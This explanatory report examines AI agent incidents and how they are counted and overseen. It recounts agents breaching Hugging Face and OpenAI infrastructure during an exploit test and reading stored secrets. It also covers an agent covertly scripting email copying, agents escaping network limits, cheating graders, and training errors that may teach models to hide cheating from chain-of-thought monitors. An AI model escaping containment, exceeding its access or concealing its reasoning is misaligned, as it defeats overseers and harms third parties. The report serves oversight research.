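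The responders on 5 July treated the breakdown as a security intrusion and fixed the flaw and the shared login that had made it possible. But the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although a team had seen it in May and other responders had found it in June. The repair therefore did not address the agents' reasons for seeking a way out. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route, and they soon set up a new message board. The Lion Air captain's maintenance log similarly left out information needed for the repair.

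OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The two accounts are not independent, because Axios drew on OpenAI's report. OpenAI's admissions are still fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a missed warning.

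### Tasks with no acceptable way to give up

Most of the agents involved in the breach were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Its creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked after the breach, it found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A simple calculation shows how large the difference is:

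*(93% ÷ 198 unsolved tasks) ÷ (7% ÷ 700 other tasks) ≈ 47*

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board. Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI also let some agents use far more reasoning than its products allow, and agents that were allowed more reasoning used the board more.

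The agents also had wrong information about the test. Many had already found the flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would check how they got it. OpenAI's internal version of the grader did not. Agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent rewarded for reporting a missing file would have less reason to look for it elsewhere. But if the reward for giving up is too large, a model may report difficult tasks as broken.

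### Slow responses after an alert

The alert finally led to action on 19 July, but the agents worked faster than the responders. The security tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security tool itself.

Stopping all work with the model was also harder than stopping one test. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the model's family, but it later found another version running and shut that down on 29 July. The company had no single tool for finding and halting every test of a given kind. Without such a tool, a complete shutdown depends on someone remembering everything that is running. OpenAI is now building one.

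OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert is also only the start of a response, as the events of 27 June showed.

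The new rules therefore cover how people respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June kept running because staff were unsure, but under the new rule they should pause a test in that situation.

A later incident suggests that such a rule is hard to follow. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the monitors flagged the event after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most severe alerts.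 Most of the delay came after the review had started, so instant detection would have saved only about 15 minutes.

OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the monitoring process had treated an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not escaped its containment. But an agent can escape by reaching an outside website, even if it finds nothing useful there.

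Some events went unnoticed for much longer. Mediafax also reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, while reviewing past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed personal data.

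### Audit logs that stopped without warning

OpenAI's staff received alerts about the agents in July, but in a separate case, involving a live product rather than a test, records stopped arriving and no alert followed. OpenAI explains on its status page that a fault had removed entries from customers' audit logs, which record account changes such as the creation of an access key or the addition of a user.

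In November 2025, OpenAI engineers split one large service into several smaller ones but failed to set a value that one of the new services needed to send its log entries. Customers could still create keys and add users, but the log entries for these actions were lost. OpenAI's alerts should have caught this, but an unrelated fault in the same part of the system had disrupted the monitoring. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem about three months later, in February 2026, when customers reported it. Engineers then fixed it in just over two hours.

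The monitoring fault was latent, and together the two faults produced a log that showed no sign of a problem. If a company's log shows no new access keys for January, either nobody created any or the log is broken, and a reader can't tell which from the log alone.

OpenAI has since added a monitor that looks for unexpected drops in each type of entry. Monitoring the types separately is sensible because losing a rare one would hardly change the total. But some changes are so rare that a month without them is normal. For those, a company could make a harmless change on a schedule, such as creating and deleting a dummy key every hour, and raise an alarm if either entry fails to appear. This would test the whole path from the event to the log, so it could catch faults that nobody has thought of.

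OpenAI rebuilt many of the missing entries from other records, but for some types of change it could restore only the latest one, and it could not recover the details of who had made each change. An investigator trying to find out what the company's agents did might therefore learn that a key was created in January, but not whether an employee or an automated program created it.

### A reversed reward in 2019

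Mistakes in training can be harder to undo than missing log entries, because they change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program called the reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function scores attempts incorrectly, training can reinforce behaviour the developers did not want.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate as low as possible. The same bug reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the writing natural, so the model kept producing fluent text instead of gibberish. Raters had been told to give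 very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model was soon writing nothing else.

The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line. A rater could probably have stopped this run, because anyone who read the output could see that something was wrong.

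### Accidental training on chains of thought

Anthropic later made a training mistake that nobody could see in the output. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the reward function access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics.

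Anthropic tries to keep the reward function from using a model's reasoning because people read that reasoning to check on the model. Suppose a model has to repair a program, writes "I'll change the tests instead" in its reasoning, and then tampers with the tests so that they pass. If the reward function scores only the finished program, leaving that sentence out doesn't raise the model's reward, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the cheating.

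If the reward function penalizes reasoning that admits to cheating, training may encourage the model to stop cheating or to keep cheating without writing about it. This could mislead a developer. In a hypothetical example, a model cheats 100 times before the training and admits it in its reasoning 90 times. Afterwards, it cheats 80 times and admits it eight times. A monitor that relies on these admissions would show a 91% fall in cheating, when the real fall is 20%.

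Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview. In one of its tests, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics, but it tells us less about what the model leaves out of its reasoning.

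Another test measures whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The exposed reasoning may have contributed to this, but Mythos Preview is also more capable than its predecessors, so the cause is unclear. Anthropic had warned that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions.

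The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was not Anthropic's first error of this kind, as the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). A separate fault had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, less than 0.01% of episodes, near the end of its training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

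Such an error can pass unnoticed because the training program does not crash, the scores keep arriving, and the model keeps improving at its tasks. Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault.

### Redwood's proposed checks

Redwood Research proposes having someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning and the samples are independent, the chance that 100 samples include none of those episodes is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The check works only if the reader knows that reasoning should not be there. It is also much weaker against rare errors. If 0.01% of episodes are affected, 100 samples have only about a 1% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance would take roughly 30,000 samples.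 Redwood therefore suggests concentrating some of the reading on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

An automatic test could cover many more episodes. A program would take a finished episode, change only the chain of thought, and run the reward function again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, it probably depends on the chain of thought. Some of the replacement text should contain an admission of cheating, because a reward function that penalises only such admissions might give the same score to two harmless passages.

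Both checks look for the error after someone has made it. A developer could also prevent the error by using shared code to remove the chain of thought from every episode before passing the episode to any reward function. A team building a new task then could not expose the chain of thought by accident, just as an agent with a read-only login cannot change data by accident. The developer would still need to test the shared code, because a failure there would affect every task at once.

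Redwood estimates that one person could have found the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks. Outsiders can easily underestimate such work, but even several times as much would cost little compared with training a leading model.

The direct harm may be modest. One researcher at Redwood Research guesses that other features of Anthropic's training do more to make its models leave things out of their reasoning. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment does not depend heavily on reading that reasoning. Redwood's main worry is that a developer that repeatedly fails to keep one thing out of training may make similar errors with a more dangerous model, when its safety case does depend on monitoring the model's reasoning. The effects could also spread if a later model learns to leave things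 out from transcripts that previous models wrote. Mythos Preview learned from such transcripts early in its training.

### Behaviour after a context reset

A developer can also struggle to explain a model's behaviour after finding it. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email, the Hindustan Times reports, so this was a near miss. Checking only the agent's sent mail would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI said it suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

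## How often control fails: incident counts, surveys and arithmetic

OpenAI could describe the email scripts because it had a record of what its agent wrote. Nobody has such records for all the AI agents in use, so researchers counting failures rely on social media posts, news stories and what companies choose to disclose. Four public counts range from 44 to more than 19,000, mostly because they count different things.

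### Posts about misbehaving agents

The Loss of Control Observatory comes closest to counting losses of control in everyday use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how the researchers look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that may be misaligned without being covert.

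The researchers collected posts on X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 such posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. An inexpensive language model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored it out of 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents.

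The study instructed the model to assume a mundane error when it was unsure whether a post showed scheming, which keeps the score below 5. This is sensible in a study of scheming, but it removes many plain accidents. Under this rule, an incident in which an agent deletes the wrong folder because its user typed the wrong name should not count.

Some accidents seem to have been counted anyway. In one of the more harmful incidents, Google's coding tool Antigravity responded to an instruction to "clear the cache" by erasing a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a scheme. Another entry matches the incident with Summer Yue's inbox and is listed under misalignment, although Yue blamed context compaction. The total therefore includes some malfunctions classified as something else and leaves out others, in unknown proportions.

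The total also depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 only 30.

To check the scoring, two human reviewers rated 52 posts. Opus 4.6's scores matched their consensus slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters because only about one screened post in 205 reached the cutoff. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 posts that reached the cutoff would be false alarms.

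The trend is probably more informative than the total. The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise, while the number of screened posts rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that the models may have changed or that people may be using more agents, but they acknowledge that users may just be posting better evidence.

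More recent figures are harder to interpret. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. But the 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March averaged ten a day, about the same as in July. If the method stayed the same, the rate had fallen by about half by June and then returned to its March level. July could still be the highest calendar month. The breach of Hugging Face also became public in July, which may have made users more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour.

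Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026. A blog post, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, calls 1,664 the running total, so it is unclear whether the figure includes incidents from 2025. Eastern Eye also reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that the Observatory thinks its count is too low.

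### METR's catalogue of deliberate acts

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, grades a much smaller number of cases in more detail. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries in June 2026, each describing an agent that took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five entries involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue deliberately excludes operator error, such as an agent wiping a database because somebody gave it the wrong list.

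Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests and included only the ones it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases just because it published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

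None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could catch every incident in the catalogue. That inference holds for the catalogue, but the catalogue is much weaker evidence about agents in general, because agents that erase the evidence are the least likely to be included. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

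### Counts based on news stories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a far larger count that covers harms from AI of every kind. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort the events into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. A language model then writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.

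OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026, up from 19,051 on 16 November. That is about 30 new entries a day, but many don't involve an AI system failing. Recent entries include a forecast that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, a central bank's warning about cyberattacks, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

Double counting is hard to avoid. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, and warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. Two entries dated 1 December seem to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers a British test on a simulated network. Conversely, the OECD records the Observatory's 300 or so July cases as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Adding the OECD's total to the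 Observatory's would therefore make no sense.

In September 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database listed Incident 1697, in which a police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The number is an identifier rather than a total, so it gives only a rough idea of the database's size.

Atherton (2025), the AI Incident Database's roundup for August to October 2025, covers incidents 1153 to 1253, or about 34 a month. Some of the events happened much earlier. A later roundup includes a manipulated video from 2023, so a high monthly count may only mean that editors were working through a backlog.

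In MIT's published analysis of the database, a language model assigns each incident a cause. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to malfunction, fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of malfunctions could still have risen. For example, if 40 of 100 incidents were malfunctions in one year and 60 of 300 were a few years later, the share would have fallen from 40% to 20% even though there were 20 more malfunctions.

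### Why a count is not a failure rate

A failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses, and none of the four counts includes the second. Even the first depends on how many failures people notice and report:

*reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported*

Suppose that 300 incidents are reported in a month and that people report 3% of failures. There were then 10,000 failures. If people gave their agents 10 million tasks that month, one task in 1,000 failed, but if they gave them 1 billion, one in 100,000 did. The same incident count fits either failure rate, and if the count doubled, the cause could be more tasks, a higher failure rate or more reporting.

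The share reported also varies between users. A software developer may post a screenshot of a deleted database within minutes, partly because other developers will find it interesting. A hospital clerk whose agent misfiles a referral has to consider patients' privacy and probably has no audience for the story. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news-based databases are biased towards stories that are novel or emotive or that involve a death. They designed the Observatory to avoid that bias, but it is biased towards people who post on X.

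The recorded causes are even less reliable than the totals. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes those breaches to the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". But the misconfiguration was an operator error, and whether the models also malfunctioned is a separate question. OECD also classed a Microsoft outage as an AI incident, even though the company denied that AI had caused it. A researcher who sorted either database by cause would mostly be counting a language model's interpretations of a few press articles.

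### What it takes to establish a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to find the causes of incidents that starts from the agent's own records. It distinguishes three types of cause, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors are problems in how developers built the agent, for example in its training data, training methods, standing instructions or scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, and include an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page.

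Cognitive errors are the type of cause closest to the harm. The agent may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms only to sort visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person. One incident can have causes of all three types, and the boundaries between the types are sometimes unclear.

Suppose the mail-order company's agent has deleted the customer entry for the son who shares his father's name and address. An investigator could start with several hypotheses and would need a different record to test each one.

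| Possible cause | Type | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding cut off the end of the instruction, which told the agent to compare dates of birth. | System | The text that entered and left the scaffolding |
| The customer database did not show dates of birth to the agent. | Contextual | What the database returned |
| The agent saw two dates of birth and took one for a typing error. | Cognitive (understanding) | The agent's chain of thought |
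| The agent meant to delete a real duplicate but entered the wrong customer number. | Cognitive (action) | The chain of thought and the exact command |

A newspaper would report all four as "AI deletes customer", so their entries in a database based on its reports would look the same. The company would need to know which one had happened, because fixing one would not fix the other three.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools, and activity logs with sensitive details removed. Developers and companies that deploy agents should keep complete logs and records of changes to the system and of each tool's state before, during and after the incident. They should show these to investigators on request. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to rerun the incident.

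Keeping those logs conflicts with privacy and costs money. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. In a case like Anthropic's test breaches, which began in April and came to light in late July, an investigator with only 30 days of logs would find nothing from before late June.

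Even full records may not show why an AI system failed. A model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached a decision. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem, the kind of interaction Perrow described in his work on accidents in complex systems.

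The framework also omits operator error, because all three types of cause describe the agent or its circumstances rather than the people supervising it. An investigator could record an excessive permission as a contextual factor without asking who granted it, or why the supervisor approved the deletion in four seconds. For accidents, it would help to also record what the supervisor saw, when she saw it and how many other requests were waiting.

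### From one run to many

Where a company does know how many times it ran an agent, the arithmetic is straightforward. If each use fails with probability *p*, it goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

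Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 independent runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one breach, 10,000 runs about 35%, and 100,000 runs about 98.6%. A company with enough users will therefore almost certainly encounter a failure that any single user is very unlikely to see.

The same formula shows why surveys of companies can produce alarming figures. A security vendor might ask firms whether an agent has done anything unauthorised in the past year and find that 80% say yes. If each firm ran 10,000 tasks and the tasks were independent, a failure rate of about one in 6,200 would produce that result. If each firm ran a million tasks, the rate would need to be only about one in 620,000. The 80% is the share of firms reporting at least one failure, so a reader who takes it as the share of tasks that fail will overstate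 the rate by a factor of thousands. The vendor also sells protection against such failures, and firms that have had a scare may be more willing to answer. If the vendor instead counts alerts among its own customers, it may know how much they use their agents, but the count covers only firms that bought its product, and an alert can be false.

The 98.6% figure assumes that runs are independent, but Anthropic's were not, because they shared one misconfiguration. In a hypothetical example, ten companies each carry out 100,000 test runs. Nine have sealed their machines properly and have no breaches. The tenth has left a connection open, and one in 2,350 of its runs ends in a breach. The average across the million runs is again one in 23,500, but a company picked at random has a 10% chance of having any breaches, rather than 98.6%, and the company with the open connection has about 43.

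A company in this position learns little from the average. It needs to know whether it is the tenth company, and it can find out by testing its connections. If it is, closing one connection will prevent all 43 breaches, whereas a random fault would recur.

The rate doesn't apply to finished products either, because it comes from tests in which models were asked to break into machines with the usual filters off. An agent that handles a customer's invoices is probably much less likely to break into a stranger's network. But it may have real passwords and can do harm in other ways, such as paying the wrong supplier, so its overall rate of harmful failures could be lower or higher than one in 23,500.

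### What a clean record can prove

Most companies that test an agent will see no serious failure. They can use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the formula above. The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

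If an AI agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a company that gives the agent 50,000 tasks a month would see about 150 failures a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Few companies can run that many for each new version of a model, which is a good reason to limit the damage one failure can do as well as to try to show that failures are rare.

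The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice any failure. Before its search, when it knew of no breaches, Anthropic could have applied the rule to all 141,006 runs and put the upper limit at about one in 47,000. The search then found breaches at twice that rate. To correct for missed failures, the limit has to be divided by the fraction that monitoring catches, so if it catches half, 3/*n* becomes 6/*n*. A company can estimate that fraction by planting a few harmless failures among its tests and counting how many its staff report.

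The limit also holds only for conditions like those of the trials, as Yue's small test inbox showed.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often respond to a small risk by adding a second safeguard. Suppose that a permission check and a human reviewer each miss one dangerous command in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same command once in 10,000 times:

*0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001*

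Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outdated list of which databases are live. The permission check allows the command because the list describes the database as a test copy, and the reviewer approves it for the same reason. The shared cause defeats both safeguards with probability 0.001, which leaves each with a separate failure probability of about 0.009:

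*0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108*

The two safeguards now fail together about once in 925 times, nearly 11 times as often as the company thinks. Each safeguard is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the change. Engineers who assess nuclear plants call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

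| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third safeguard that relies on the same list adds almost no protection. With only two safeguards, halving the shared fraction to a twentieth would lower the rate of joint failure to about one in 1,700. The correlated drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe would gradually raise the shared fraction without any change that staff would recognise as a failure.

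A tenth is only an illustration, and nobody has published a measured value for AI agents' safeguards. A company could estimate its own by sending 1,000 harmless dummy commands through both safeguards and recording which ones each misses. If each misses about ten and the misses are independent, both should miss the same command in only about one such test in ten. Two or more joint misses would happen by chance in about one test in 200, so they would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The test can reveal only shared faults that the dummy commands trigger. If the people who write the commands work from the same outdated list, they will probably miss the fault too.

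## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The human reviewer in that example, who misses only one dangerous command in 100, would do much better than most people do in experiments. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people are poor monitors of machines that usually work. Researchers have tested versions of that claim ever since, first with simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors who use chatbots.

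Researchers have studied two overlapping problems in people who supervise automation: automation complacency, like that of the Uber driver in Tempe, and automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice.

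### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

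After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. High reliability alone can't explain this, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. People seem to have settled into a fixed habit of checking when reliability was constant, but kept looking when it changed.

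When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the monitoring task, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the participants were able to monitor the system but mostly failed to do so when they had other work. This is a problem for supervising AI agents, because people usually hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else.

Not every experiment has found complacency. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, a computer aid pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. The experimenters expected people with the aid to overlook more of the conflicts it missed than people who had never had an aid, but the results did not support this. One possible reason is that watching the display was the participants' main job. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no complacency in the condition where this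 was the case.

### What happens as machines do more

Automation comes in degrees. A hospital system might only flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through an automatic pump. A meta-analysis pooled the results of 18 experiments that compared lower degrees of automation with higher ones.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. A tau of +1 means performance always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means no consistent relation.

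| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to help in routine operation but hurt when it fails. The pattern is far from uniform. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement. Tau also measures only how consistently the order held, so a recovery that takes half a second longer can count as much as one that fails completely.

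The researchers found a much stronger trade-off in six experiments that compared systems that only inform people with systems that choose an action for them. Tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. If that is right, designers should let the machine analyse the situation and leave some of the decisions to people. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so the stronger trade-off is a plausible hypothesis with little evidence behind it. It would matter a good deal for AI agents, which normally choose the command themselves and ask a person only to approve it.

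### How long drivers take to resume control

A supervisor can notice a failure and still act too late. Researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly in partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from an alert or a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

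Much of the variation came from the circumstances. These are the differences that Zhang and colleagues found between pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver has more time before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
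| The car gives an alert | 0.58 seconds faster |
| The alert makes a sound instead of only showing a light or message | 1.41 seconds faster, from five or fewer studies |

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time (second row) because they use it, so the overall average mixes how fast drivers can respond with how fast they think they need to. It also measures only the first response. Two earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues looked at whether the driver succeeds. One concluded that anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds is probably enough.

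An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82). If drivers averaged three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their times had the long tail typical of human responses, about one driver in 20 would need at least nearly six seconds. A designer who allowed four seconds because the average was three would give many drivers too little time.

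*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, another meta-analysis, covers 51 studies and contradicts some of these findings. It associates heavier traffic with takeovers about 11% faster, while Zhang and colleagues found them about half a second slower. It also links urgent requests to slower takeovers, while Zhang and colleagues link urgent situations to faster ones, though the two teams may have defined urgency differently. Both found that alerts help. Across the 51 studies, faster takeovers were also associated with harsher braking and swerving and with moderately more crashes. Haste may cause crashes, or very dangerous situations may cause both haste and crashes. Either way, takeover speed is a poor measure of whether the driver regained control.

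People supervising AI agents will probably take longer than this to intervene. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road, with one or two familiar controls. If the mail-order company's agent deletes 20 records a second, it would delete 54 before an engineer as quick as the average driver stopped it. But the engineer is likely to be in another window or another room, and she has to work out what the agent is doing before she knows whether to stop it. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, staff took more than two hours to stop the run after a person began reviewing the alert.

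### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Since 2025, researchers have run randomised trials in which professionals, mostly doctors, receive wrong advice from language models. These trials resemble the work of approving an agent's proposal more closely than driving studies do, because the doctor has to judge a fluent written recommendation that is usually right.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them could consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was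 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. The doctors given flawed advice also got less correct advice, so they would have scored lower even if they had rejected every error. For example, if doctors scored 75% alone and 85% with correct advice, a group that got correct advice on three cases and ignored wrong advice on the other three would average 80%. That group would score five points below one with correct advice on all six cases, even with no automation bias.

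This would explain the whole 14-point gap only if correct advice raised scores by 28 points. A benefit that large looks unlikely, because in an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over ordinary reference sources. So a fair part of the gap is probably real deference to wrong advice, though the trial that found the gap can't show exactly how much.

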